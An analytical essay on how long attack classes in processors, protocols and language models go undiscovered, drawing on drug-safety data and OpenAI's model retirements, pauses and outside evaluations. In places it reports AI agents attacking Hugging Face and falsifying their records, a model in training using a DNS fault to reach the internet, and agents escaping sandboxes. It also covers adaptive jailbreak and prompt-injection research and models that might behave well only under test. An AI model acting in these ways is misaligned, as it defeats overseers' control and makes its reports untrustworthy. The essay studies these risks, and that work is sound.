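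The same formula works for attack classes if the chance of discovery is constant. With *p* at 0.5, after one year without a discovery, the chance that the class becomes public in the next year is at most 17 per cent, whatever the mean lag. For the next ten years, the limit is about 40 per cent. But a class that is extremely hard to find is unlikely to surface next year, even though it is almost as likely to exist as it was at release. A record without discoveries is therefore better evidence that the next year will be quiet than that the design is sound. Strigini and Povyakalo similarly warn that the worst-case assumption for one question may be optimistic for another.

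Their method also assumes that past and future use are alike and that each use is an independent trial. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that failures are often correlated and that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal. For attack classes, the chance of discovery can change abruptly when researchers turn to a new subject, as they did with processors. If nobody was looking during the years without reports, or if the only people who found the class kept it secret, *S*(*t*) stays at 1 and the lack of reports is no evidence.

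Clark and colleagues point out that, under some models of how people find flaws, software that has stood the "test of time" is a good choice for reuse in other systems. This advice is wrong if the models are wrong.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which three people look for an attack should count for less than a year in which three thousand do. One way to allow for this is *S* = exp(−*kE*), where *E* is the total search effort since the feature appeared and *k* measures how easily searchers can find the class.

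If effort doubles every year, about half of all the effort ever spent falls in the latest year. Suppose researchers spend one unit of effort in a field's first year and double it each year after, and a class takes 700 units to have an even chance of discovery. If the feature that enables the class was there from the start, the class reaches an even chance of discovery after about nine and a half years. If the feature appears ten years in, an equally well-hidden class reaches that chance nine months later.

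Lags from the 1990s may therefore greatly overstate how long attack classes in new features will stay undiscovered. The 22-year lag for speculative execution includes many years in which few people studied processors for leaks. The formula reduces to the earlier one based on years if research effort is constant, and it gives longer lags if researchers lose interest.

The formula also assumes that the extra effort could find the class. For AI tools that search code for familiar mistakes, *k* may be close to zero if the class depends on an unwritten assumption. Ideally, each kind of effort would have its own *k*. In *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues (2022) tried this on a practice website built with deliberate flaws. They recorded the hours they spent on each testing activity and the number of flaws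 they found. A model that used those hours predicted later discoveries better than a standard model based on time alone. They had to collect the data themselves because suitable records were not readily available. A practice site full of known kinds of flaw also provides little evidence about new classes.

Other researchers have estimated effort from the number of people who use a product, and *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Ozment, 2007) describes one such model. It would have greatly overestimated the effort spent looking for Spectre, because huge numbers of people used the vulnerable processors but hardly any examined how they worked. Ozment considers most models of this type theoretically unsound, particularly because they treat discoveries as independent. The work that led from KASLR to Meltdown is an example of discoveries that depended on earlier ones.

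Even for ordinary bugs, the best model of discovery depends on a product's age. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) tested existing models on web browsers and rejected some outright. A straight line worked best for young browsers, whose flaws were reported at a steady rate. S-shaped curves that eventually level off worked better for older ones. A straight line never levels off, so the best model for a young product cannot estimate how many flaws are left.

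Developers of AI systems can count tests instead of hours or years. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure not seen before. Their work builds on the Good-Turing method, which estimates that chance by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If eight kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session will contain a new kind is about 0.8 per cent. The new method lets a developer check the limit after every test and stop when it is low enough, without weakening the statistical guarantee.

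The guarantee requires test sessions that resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, and a reliable method of recognising failures. Attack classes can violate both conditions. An attacker chooses inputs that ordinary users would almost never enter, so a class can be very dangerous even if it rarely appears in normal sessions. And a test that examined only outputs would miss a side-channel attack.

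*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how effective the worst query in a large deployment will be, which is closer to the attacker's situation. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, its better method forecast the result for 10,000 to 90,000 queries to within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. But the testers have to know which behaviour to measure, so the forecasts do not help with a class that nobody has thought of.

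### Famous cases and missing ones

Truncation makes lags look too short, but a preference for writing about classes with long lags has the opposite effect. Suppose that the true mean lag is five years, with a constant chance of discovery over time, but people write only about classes that took more than ten. About 14 per cent of classes qualify, and their average lag is 15 years. Under a milder preference, where a class's chance of becoming famous is proportional to its lag, the average lag of famous classes is still 10 years, twice the true mean.

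This bias toward long lags can arise even if nobody selects for them deliberately. A class that stays hidden for 20 years usually affects many more products by the time it is found than one discovered after two months, so its discovery is bigger news. The bias would disappear only if a class's fame were unrelated to its lag.

Classes that designers notice in time are missing from the record. Ozment mentions that testers may find a flaw before release, so that it is "discovered before it is born". A designer who drops a feature because of a danger may leave no public record of the decision. If designers catch half of all classes this way, and those lags are counted as zero, the average lag over all classes is half the recorded average. This difference matters to anyone judging how well designers foresee problems, but less to an operator, whose system contains only the classes that designers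 missed.

These biases do not cancel in any predictable way. Truncation is the main bias in a young field but is weak in an old one, where the bias toward famous cases has had decades to build up. The 22 years for speculative execution is therefore probably too long and the median of about 15 months for language models too short, so comparing them probably exaggerates the difference.

### What a proper dataset would contain

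Seaman and colleagues say that, ideally, researchers would choose people at the initial event, such as the first symptoms, and follow them forward. For attack classes, researchers would list design features as they appear, before anyone knows which ones attackers can exploit, and keep those with no known attack in the data.

Counting the time that undiscovered classes have stayed hidden can greatly change the estimated mean lag. Suppose 100 hidden classes have a true mean lag of 20 years. After five years, researchers have found 22 of them, with an average lag of 2.4 years, and the other 78 have stayed hidden for five years each. Together, the classes have spent about 443 years undiscovered. Dividing this by the 22 discoveries gives about 20 years, the true mean.

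In practice, researchers can't count the undiscovered classes, because they can count features but not every feature makes an attack class possible. If 22 of 100 features lead to attacks within five years, there may be 100 classes with a mean lag of 20 years, which leaves 78 undiscovered. There may also be only 35 classes with a mean lag of five years, which leaves 13. The observed lags would average 2.4 years in the first case and 2.1 in the second, too close to tell apart with 22 discoveries. After 20 years the difference would be obvious, with about 63 discoveries in the first case and 34 in the second.

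The dataset would also need several dates for each class. For single flaws, Ozment distinguishes the dates when the flaw enters the code, the product goes on sale, someone first finds the flaw, the maker learns of it and the public learns of it. A dataset of classes would add the dates of the first hint and of general recognition. It would also record search effort by type each year and the dangers that designers removed before release. Its compilers would have to decide in advance how to tell a new class from a variant.

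Researchers could take processor manuals and internet standards published in 1995, list every feature they describe, and check which ones have since made an attack possible. The people who wrote those documents did not know which features would become famous, so the list would not favor the famous ones. It would also already cover three decades, so researchers would not have to wait 20 years for results. They would still lack a record of who was searching for attacks and how hard, which they would need to use the lags of 1995 features to forecast the lag for a feature introduced today.

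## Whether computer security is a fair comparison for AI

A list of features from 1995 can help forecast discovery lags in AI only if AI systems resemble the processors and protocols on the list. Computer security is the obvious reference class, or set of past cases to forecast from, for attacks on language models, but people who work on AI disagree about whether it suits AI's failures in general. They have mostly argued about how hard it will be to make AI safe, not about how long its failures will take to find. The answers could differ, because a failure that goes unnoticed for ten years may be fixable in an afternoon.

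### The argument for the comparison

Processors and language models are both too complex for anyone to understand fully. Attackers have exploited details that the designers' descriptions of both left out, such as timing and packet sizes, and developers of both test mainly for failures they know about. The description of a model probably leaves out more, because nobody has written down what it should do with every input.

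Resemblances like these prove little by themselves, since a hospital is also complex and also tests for known problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has long warned about advanced AI, offers a mechanism in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional conversation between a philanthropist and a security expert. Suppose that a system accepts one-kilobyte inputs, and that 10¹⁰⁰ of the about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make it misbehave. A random input then has a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of doing so. Testing a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly not find a harmful one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the system may be able to work one out.

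Yudkowsky argues that finding a flaw depends more on the search than on whether the searcher is hostile. The comparison therefore extends to AI training, which is also a search. Reinforcement learning can find a scoring flaw that random behaviour would almost never hit, as OpenAI's boat-racing program did with no attacker involved.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes ordinary paranoia from a security mindset, a term he takes from Schneier. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines an attack and blocks it, for example by encrypting the file of users' passwords and hiding the key. A programmer with a security mindset dislikes having to assume that nobody will read the file, and so stores only a one-way hash of each password, which even the computer can't turn back into the password. For AI, Yudkowsky suggests a system that stops and waits for a programmer whenever its abilities improve by more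 than a set amount, so that its safety wouldn't depend on anyone's guess about how fast it could improve.

The history of attack classes, from relay attacks to Spectre, supports this emphasis on assumptions. Every successful attack contradicts some assumption, but a designer has thousands to consider, and the faulty one is much easier to identify after the attack is discovered.

In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky adds that a truly new kind of system has no best practices to copy. Its developers fix the faults that ordinary testing reveals and ship the product, leaving somebody else to find the holes that only a deliberate search would reveal.

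Both dialogues are fiction and contain no measurements, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports some. The researchers broke twelve defences, which worked by adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering text with a second model, or using a secret that the attacker was not supposed to know. One of the trained defences had let through 2 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, but an automatic search that adapted to it succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who beat every defence they faced. On a selected set of scenarios, the automatic search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the participants, collectively, 100 per cent.

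Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing a language model's defences has more in common with computer security than with fooling image-recognition programs. After researchers learned to fool those programs by slightly altering a picture, algorithms that needed little computation soon did it far better than people could. Algorithms had seldom outdone people in computer security, where new attacks came mainly from human ingenuity, aided by tools. People were also better than algorithms at attacking language models.

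The human score is less impressive than it looks because it pools the efforts of hundreds of people. Automatic search has also improved, as Google DeepMind's 2026 tests of teams of AI attackers show. More importantly for discovery lags, every attack in the study belonged to one of two known classes, prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules). The results are good evidence that language models resemble other computer systems once people know an attack class, but they don't show how long the next class will take to find.

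### The argument against it

The best-known objection comes from the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, whose *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) responds to a podcast interview. Pope argues that most fields are not like security and that machine learning has strange properties of its own. For example, swapping two neighbouring layers of a model does little harm, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. Researchers can add together the changes that fine-tuning made for two different tasks and get a model that is good at both. A model doubled in size with no other adjustments will usually still work and may well be more robust, whereas a rocket with a fuel tank twice the size would explode.

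These examples show that models tolerate arbitrary changes, but Yudkowsky's argument concerns inputs that someone has searched for. A few months after Pope's essay, researchers published optimised strings of tokens that worked against the kind of models he describes. This tolerance may even make flaws take longer to discover. A badly built rocket fails on its first flight, whereas a model with flawed training data can keep giving good answers, like the one that suggested theft only when asked about the maritime industry.

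Pope is more persuasive when he argues that training has no attacker. If a security product blocks 99 per cent of new attacks, attackers study it and it soon blocks almost none. But a training method that gives a model good values 99 per cent of the time will go on doing so, because the training process does not adapt to defeat it. Pope accepts that users attack finished models, but points out that ChatGPT does not try to jailbreak itself. People aren't perfectly robust either, since starvation or extreme pain could make anyone act badly. He thinks what matters is whether a person or a model seeks out or avoids situations that would make them act badly.

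A method that works 99 per cent of the time has different consequences in computer security and AI training. An attacker who succeeds once in every hundred attempts will soon get through, because a computer can make hundreds. A developer who trains one model by Pope's method has a 1 per cent chance of a bad result, but an industry that trains a hundred has a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much damage one bad model could do and whether anyone could identify it.

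The two disagree less about training itself than their tone suggests. Pope advises preventing bad habits by not rewarding them. He adds that this is hard because developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward, which leaves room for reward hacking. Pope also concedes that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he denies that this possibility makes today's work on training adversarial.

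The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a partial test of his position. No user told OpenAI's agents to attack that company or to falsify their records, so adversarial behaviour no longer comes only from users. The attack is weaker evidence against his claim about training a model's values, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and many of them were trying to get a good score.

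In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offer vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. Barnett and his co-authors have a stake in the dispute, since their critics tell them that their own work will destroy the world. Still, the complaint fits the 2017 dialogues fairly well and, to some extent, Pope's use of rockets.

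Parts of the dispute are empirical. Researchers can measure whether defences survive attackers who adapt, and so far the results favour the comparison with security. They can also test Pope's claim that larger models are more robust, but the evidence is mixed. Gemini 4 Argon resisted far more attacks than Google's Flash models, but emergent misalignment was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in weaker models. Researchers could also measure how often a training method produces a model with hidden bad tendencies if they had tests that such a model could not pass by behaving well only when watched. No experiment can settle whether a 1 per cent chance of a bad model is tolerable.

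### How the differences affect the lag

The number of people who use AI systems is the clearest reason to expect shorter lags than in computer security. Testing a processor for leaks took specialist knowledge and often months of work, but anyone who can type can test a chatbot. Users can therefore discover failures that show up in ordinary conversation, like GPT-4o's flattery, within days. But Yudkowsky's arithmetic also applies to users, and having many of them does little to shorten the lag for less visible failures. People who want recipes or homework help are not searching for failures, and none of them would notice that packet sizes were revealing their conversations.

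Automatic search should shorten lags too, though mainly for known classes. AI tools already find old bugs cheaply, and if the chance of discovery depends on search effort, more effort leads to earlier discoveries. But the automatic attacks that Nasr and colleagues found most promising improve by using a score that measures how close each attempt came to success, and nobody can write such a score for an unimagined kind of failure. Whether AI systems can find new classes by questioning assumptions is an open empirical question.

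Developers train models instead of specifying them, which probably lengthens the delay before an attack class is discovered. A processor's designers could in principle have listed what each feature relied on, but no such list exists for what a model has learned. Subliminal learning stayed undiscovered for about ten years even though the experiment that revealed it was simple. However, a researcher can fine-tune a small model in hours, while hardly anyone outside a chip company can build a modified processor, so the extra delay may shrink as more people run such experiments.

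Each new release changes a model's behaviour and may interrupt the search for failures. Suppose that a failure takes two years to find on average, with a constant chance of discovery, and that the developer replaces the model after six months. The chance that anyone finds the failure before then is 22 per cent. If the next model has the same failure, researchers can continue their earlier work, as they have with prompt injection since GPT-3. If it doesn't, the failure may never be recorded, although people relied on the model for six months. Frequent releases therefore delay the discovery of failures that come and go between training runs, but make little difference to those that come from the basic design.

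An ordinary processor behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but a model might behave well only during tests. If so, more tests of the same kind would not shorten the lag, and passing them would not be evidence of safety. The agents' falsified records are a milder example of concealment, since investigators uncovered them. Pope expects a model with good values to protect itself against inputs that could corrupt it, and such a model might also report its own weaknesses. Concealment could lengthen the lag more than any other difference between AI and computer security, and the history of processors and protocols offers almost no guidance on it.

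Finally, many AI failures need no attacker. Ordinary use reveals the common ones, so their lags should be short. But criminals have no reason to look for a rare failure they can't exploit, and the people it harms may put it down to bad luck. This probably lengthens the lag for failures that are rare or slow to take effect. Medicine has decades of data on such harm.

### Safety problems in approved drugs

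Drug side effects occur without an attacker, in a body that was not built to a specification. Companies test drugs on people before approval, but a trial covers a limited number of patients for a limited time, so some harms appear only in general use. Regulators list the drugs they approve, so researchers can track every drug from approval, including those with no known problem. Nobody has yet done this for the design features of computers.

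*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) counted three kinds of safety event among all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010: withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label) and the FDA's public safety communications. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 drugs (32 per cent) had at least one such event, though only three events were withdrawals. Among the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and half of the first events came between 2.5 and 6 years after approval.

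A quarter of the first events came more than six years after approval. If every drug had had the same chance of a first event each year, about a quarter would have come after more than eight years, so discoveries seem to slow down with time. Either most of the serious problems had already come out, or fewer people were looking.

The speed of approval alone does not explain why some drugs in the study had more events than others. Drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on less complete evidence, had events at 2.2 times the rate of others, but drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate.

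The results also depend on how serious an event has to be to count. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, reports that 69 per cent had some safety-related change to their labels, but only 14.5 per cent had a serious one, after an average of four years. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, 69 per cent of 52 cancer drugs had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years, but most of these drugs had only milder warnings. Anyone dating AI failures also has to decide how serious a failure must be to count, because the same cause can produce a slightly odd answer or a dangerous one.

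*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) separates the first report of a problem from the response to it, a distinction similar to that between a first hint and general recognition. The median time was eight years from a drug's launch to the first reported adverse reaction, and six years from that report to the first withdrawal in any country. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were four years and three years.

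Onakpoya and colleagues attribute the earlier reports largely to better monitoring. Right truncation probably accounts for some of the change, because a drug launched in 2000 could enter their sample only if some country had withdrawn it by 2014. They also found that quicker reports did not lead to correspondingly quicker withdrawals. Even in an industry with regulation and formal trials, the best evidence before a withdrawal was a collection of individual case reports in 71 per cent of cases.

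Drug data are a better guide to AI's accidental failures than to attacks, because patients do not search for the most harmful combination of doses. They are also a better guide to failures of single products than to new kinds of failure, because the most common reason for withdrawal was liver damage, which doctors already knew some drugs could cause. The median of 4.2 years is therefore more comparable to the lifetime of a single security bug, which averages about four years in open-source programs, than to the discovery lag of an attack class. A kind of harm that nobody had thought to look for could take longer to discover.

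## How long AI systems run before their failures are known

Language models stay in use for much less time than drugs, which can be sold for decades with an undiscovered side effect. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* and retired it from ChatGPT on 14 October, less than six months later. Other companies' programs could still use the model through OpenAI's API, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces OpenAI's notices. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), and generally intends to retire models two generations behind the newest.

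Models last longer in the API, where OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action. The table combines OpenAI's shutdown list with the notices above and its *Model Release Notes*.

| Model | Released | Left ChatGPT | Time in ChatGPT | API shutdown | Time in the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | February 2026 | 21 months | January 2027 | 32 months |
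| GPT-5 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | March 2026 | 4 months | April 2027 | 17 months |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | October 2026 | Under 6 months | No date yet | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | December 2026 | 5½ months | No date yet | Unknown |

Anthropic keeps its models available in its own API for similar periods. Its *Model deprecations* shows that Claude Opus 4.1 was available for 12 months and Opus 4 for 13, and that Sonnet 4.5 is scheduled to retire on 30 November 2026, after 14 months.

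Researchers took a median of about 15 months to discover the eleven attack classes they have found in language models, counting from the release of the feature that made each attack possible. Eight took longer than six months, so a model released with the feature and kept in ChatGPT for six months would have been removed before anyone demonstrated them. Four of those eight took longer than 17 months, so a model offered in the API for that long would also have been withdrawn before they were demonstrated. The true proportions are probably higher, because the field is too young for anyone to have observed long lags.

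### What the next model inherits

Retiring a model removes a failure only if the failure came from that model's own training. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, its users' conversations continued automatically on newer models. Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) records the same for GPT-5.2, whose conversations moved to GPT-5.5 in June 2026. The new model read the old text, including any instructions an attacker had hidden there, as part of the same single stream. According to Quartz, GPT-5.5 Instant could also draw on the user's past chats, uploaded files and Gmail. Files and emails can contain text written by strangers.

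For prompt injection and similar attack classes, the lag is counted from when the design entered use, not from when the current model did. Systems that put instructions and data in a single text stream have been in commercial use since June 2020, but an operator who switches models every six months and restarts the count each time will never have a record longer than six months. An operator also needs to record when each model entered use, because the design's years of use are not evidence about the newest model, which may have picked up a bad tendency in its own training.

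Retirement also makes failures harder to date. Kim and colleagues could work out when Rowhammer became possible because old memory modules still existed, but outsiders cannot run a retired model. Anthropic lists the loss to researchers as one disadvantage of retiring models. It has promised to preserve its models' parameters and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API on 14 January 2027. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and subliminal learning in GPT-4.1. On 6 January 2027, OpenAI will stop its last self-service fine-tuning customers from training new versions of its models. This will prevent customers from accidentally causing either failure, but it will also remove the access that outsiders used to find both. Researchers will still be able to fine-tune models whose parameters are public.

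### Counting the people exposed

The harm an undiscovered attack class can do depends on how many people use the system and how long the class stays undiscovered. A rough measure is the number of users multiplied by the months from deployment to the first working attack.

ChatGPT ran for about 15 months, from November 2022 to March 2024, before the packet-size attack on its encrypted replies became known. It had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and far fewer before then. Assuming a round average of 100 million users over the 15 months, the exposure was 1.5 billion user-months. This greatly overstates the likely harm, because an eavesdropper had to be able to record a user's connection. Replacing the model would not have fixed the leak, which came from how the service sent its text.

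A growing service accumulates most of its exposure late in the lag. If the number of users doubles every six months, the last six months of a 15-month lag account for 61 per cent of the exposure. Finding the attack six months sooner would avoid all of that exposure while shortening the lag by 40 per cent. A service with a steady 500 million users would accumulate 7.5 billion user-months of exposure over the same 15 months.

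### Measures that could shorten the lag

The most direct attempt to find unknown failures sooner is the use of outside evaluators. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI hopes they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The agreements are narrower than that hope. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will spend four months checking four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR proposed a broad survey, but will look for misbehaviour that existing tests may have missed in only one large training run. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but argues that it falls well short of the pledge by OpenAI's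 chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. The claims Apollo will check all concern a known danger. METR may have a better chance of finding a new one, because it can set its own priorities within the run.

Bug bounties and prize competitions pay many people to look for attacks, but the rules have to state in advance what counts as a success. Every successful attack in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe was an indirect prompt injection. Someone who can earn money from a known attack has little reason to spend months questioning an assumption that may be sound.

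Governments have mostly relied on documentation and reporting. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, both of which cover serious incident reporting. The duty to report begins only when someone notices an incident, so it can't reveal an attack that leaves no trace. Reporting could still shorten the time from the first case to general recognition, especially for accidents, much as individual case reports do for drugs. There may be many incidents to report. According to ITPro, California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

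Under the EU rules, OpenAI has also committed to review its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. On that minimum schedule, GPT-5.5 could have been added to ChatGPT and removed between two reviews. OpenAI must also update the reports if new integrations increase the risk. This requirement is more useful for attack classes, because a new connection is often what makes them possible.

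In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Writing one might expose an assumption like "the key is near if it answers", but only if the author realises the argument depends on it. OpenAI acknowledges that these documents will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity.

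### Measures that limit the harm

A developer can withdraw a faulty model quickly if it has a sound one to restore. OpenAI reversed the flattering GPT-4o update within days. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, because automatic monitoring had flagged more of the model's output. An internal control system at OpenAI can now stop output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by IT之家.

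Withdrawing a model is much less useful when the flaw is in its design. Every earlier language model also reads instructions and data in one stream, so going back a version would not stop prompt injection. Owners of vulnerable processors in January 2018 similarly had no unaffected alternative to buy. OpenAI also cannot recall the two models it released in August 2025 for people to run on their own computers.

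Users may resist even the orderly retirement of a model. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after first trying to remove it, because some subscribers wanted more time and liked the model's warmth (OpenAI, 2026). By January 2026, only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, which would be half a million people if ChatGPT had 500 million users.

Staged access limits harm by exposing few people at first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages with a safety review between them. Models first run in isolated research systems, then OpenAI's employees use them for practical work, and finally outside customers get access. OpenAI has used this process to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. But a model at the second stage can already do damage, because employees may connect it to the internet, their messages and the company's code.

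### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, in August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research systems and tested them by attacking them. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI was using smaller runs and tests to assess model behaviour and check its safeguards.

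On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in the network's DNS settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI says in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* that frontier training will continue to run without live internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

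OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had some internet access, and they escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

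The search was productive, but the flaws OpenAI describes are software bugs and wrong settings, which are familiar kinds of fault. The August search was also incomplete. A month after OpenAI tested its defences, a model got past them through a fault that the tests had either missed or been run too early to catch.

### Searching without many users

One objection to pauses and slow releases is that people learn little about a system nobody uses. If an attack class has a 50 per cent chance of being discovered within 15 months, searching at the usual rate during an 11-day pause has less than a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

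Testers also have far fewer conversations with a system than the public does. Before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. If 100 testers each had 100 conversations a day for 60 days, they would have 600,000 in total. If ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users each had one conversation a week, they would pass that total in about 12 minutes. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations would have a 45 per cent chance of appearing at least once in the test, but would appear an average of 500 times a week in public use.

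A small, well-directed search can find flaws that ordinary use never would, such as the packet-size leak. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute used access that OpenAI had arranged to produce more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to product fixes. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports that US government testers found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Their demonstration attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. These were flaws in particular products and safeguards, but they show that an effective search does not need millions of users.

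Whether staged access reduces total exposure depends on who finds the failure. Suppose ordinary users reveal it after an average of 100 million user-months. That takes about six days with 500 million users and 20 months with 5 million, so a slower release spreads the same expected exposure before discovery over a longer time. It does leave fewer people exposed while the developer prepares a repair.

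If specialists find the failure after 15 months, however many people use the product, restricting it to 5 million users instead of 500 million cuts the exposure from 7.5 billion user-months to 75 million. Specialists found most of the attack classes described here, from those on keyless cars to Spectre, while users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. Staged access should therefore reduce exposure more for attack classes than for failures that show up in ordinary conversation.

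That benefit shrinks if the restrictions also keep researchers out or stop them from publishing. Under the November agreements, Transluce can study unreleased OpenAI models but, according to Mowshowitz, cannot publish its results on internal-only models. If Transluce found a new attack class in one of those models, other developers using the same design might not learn of it.
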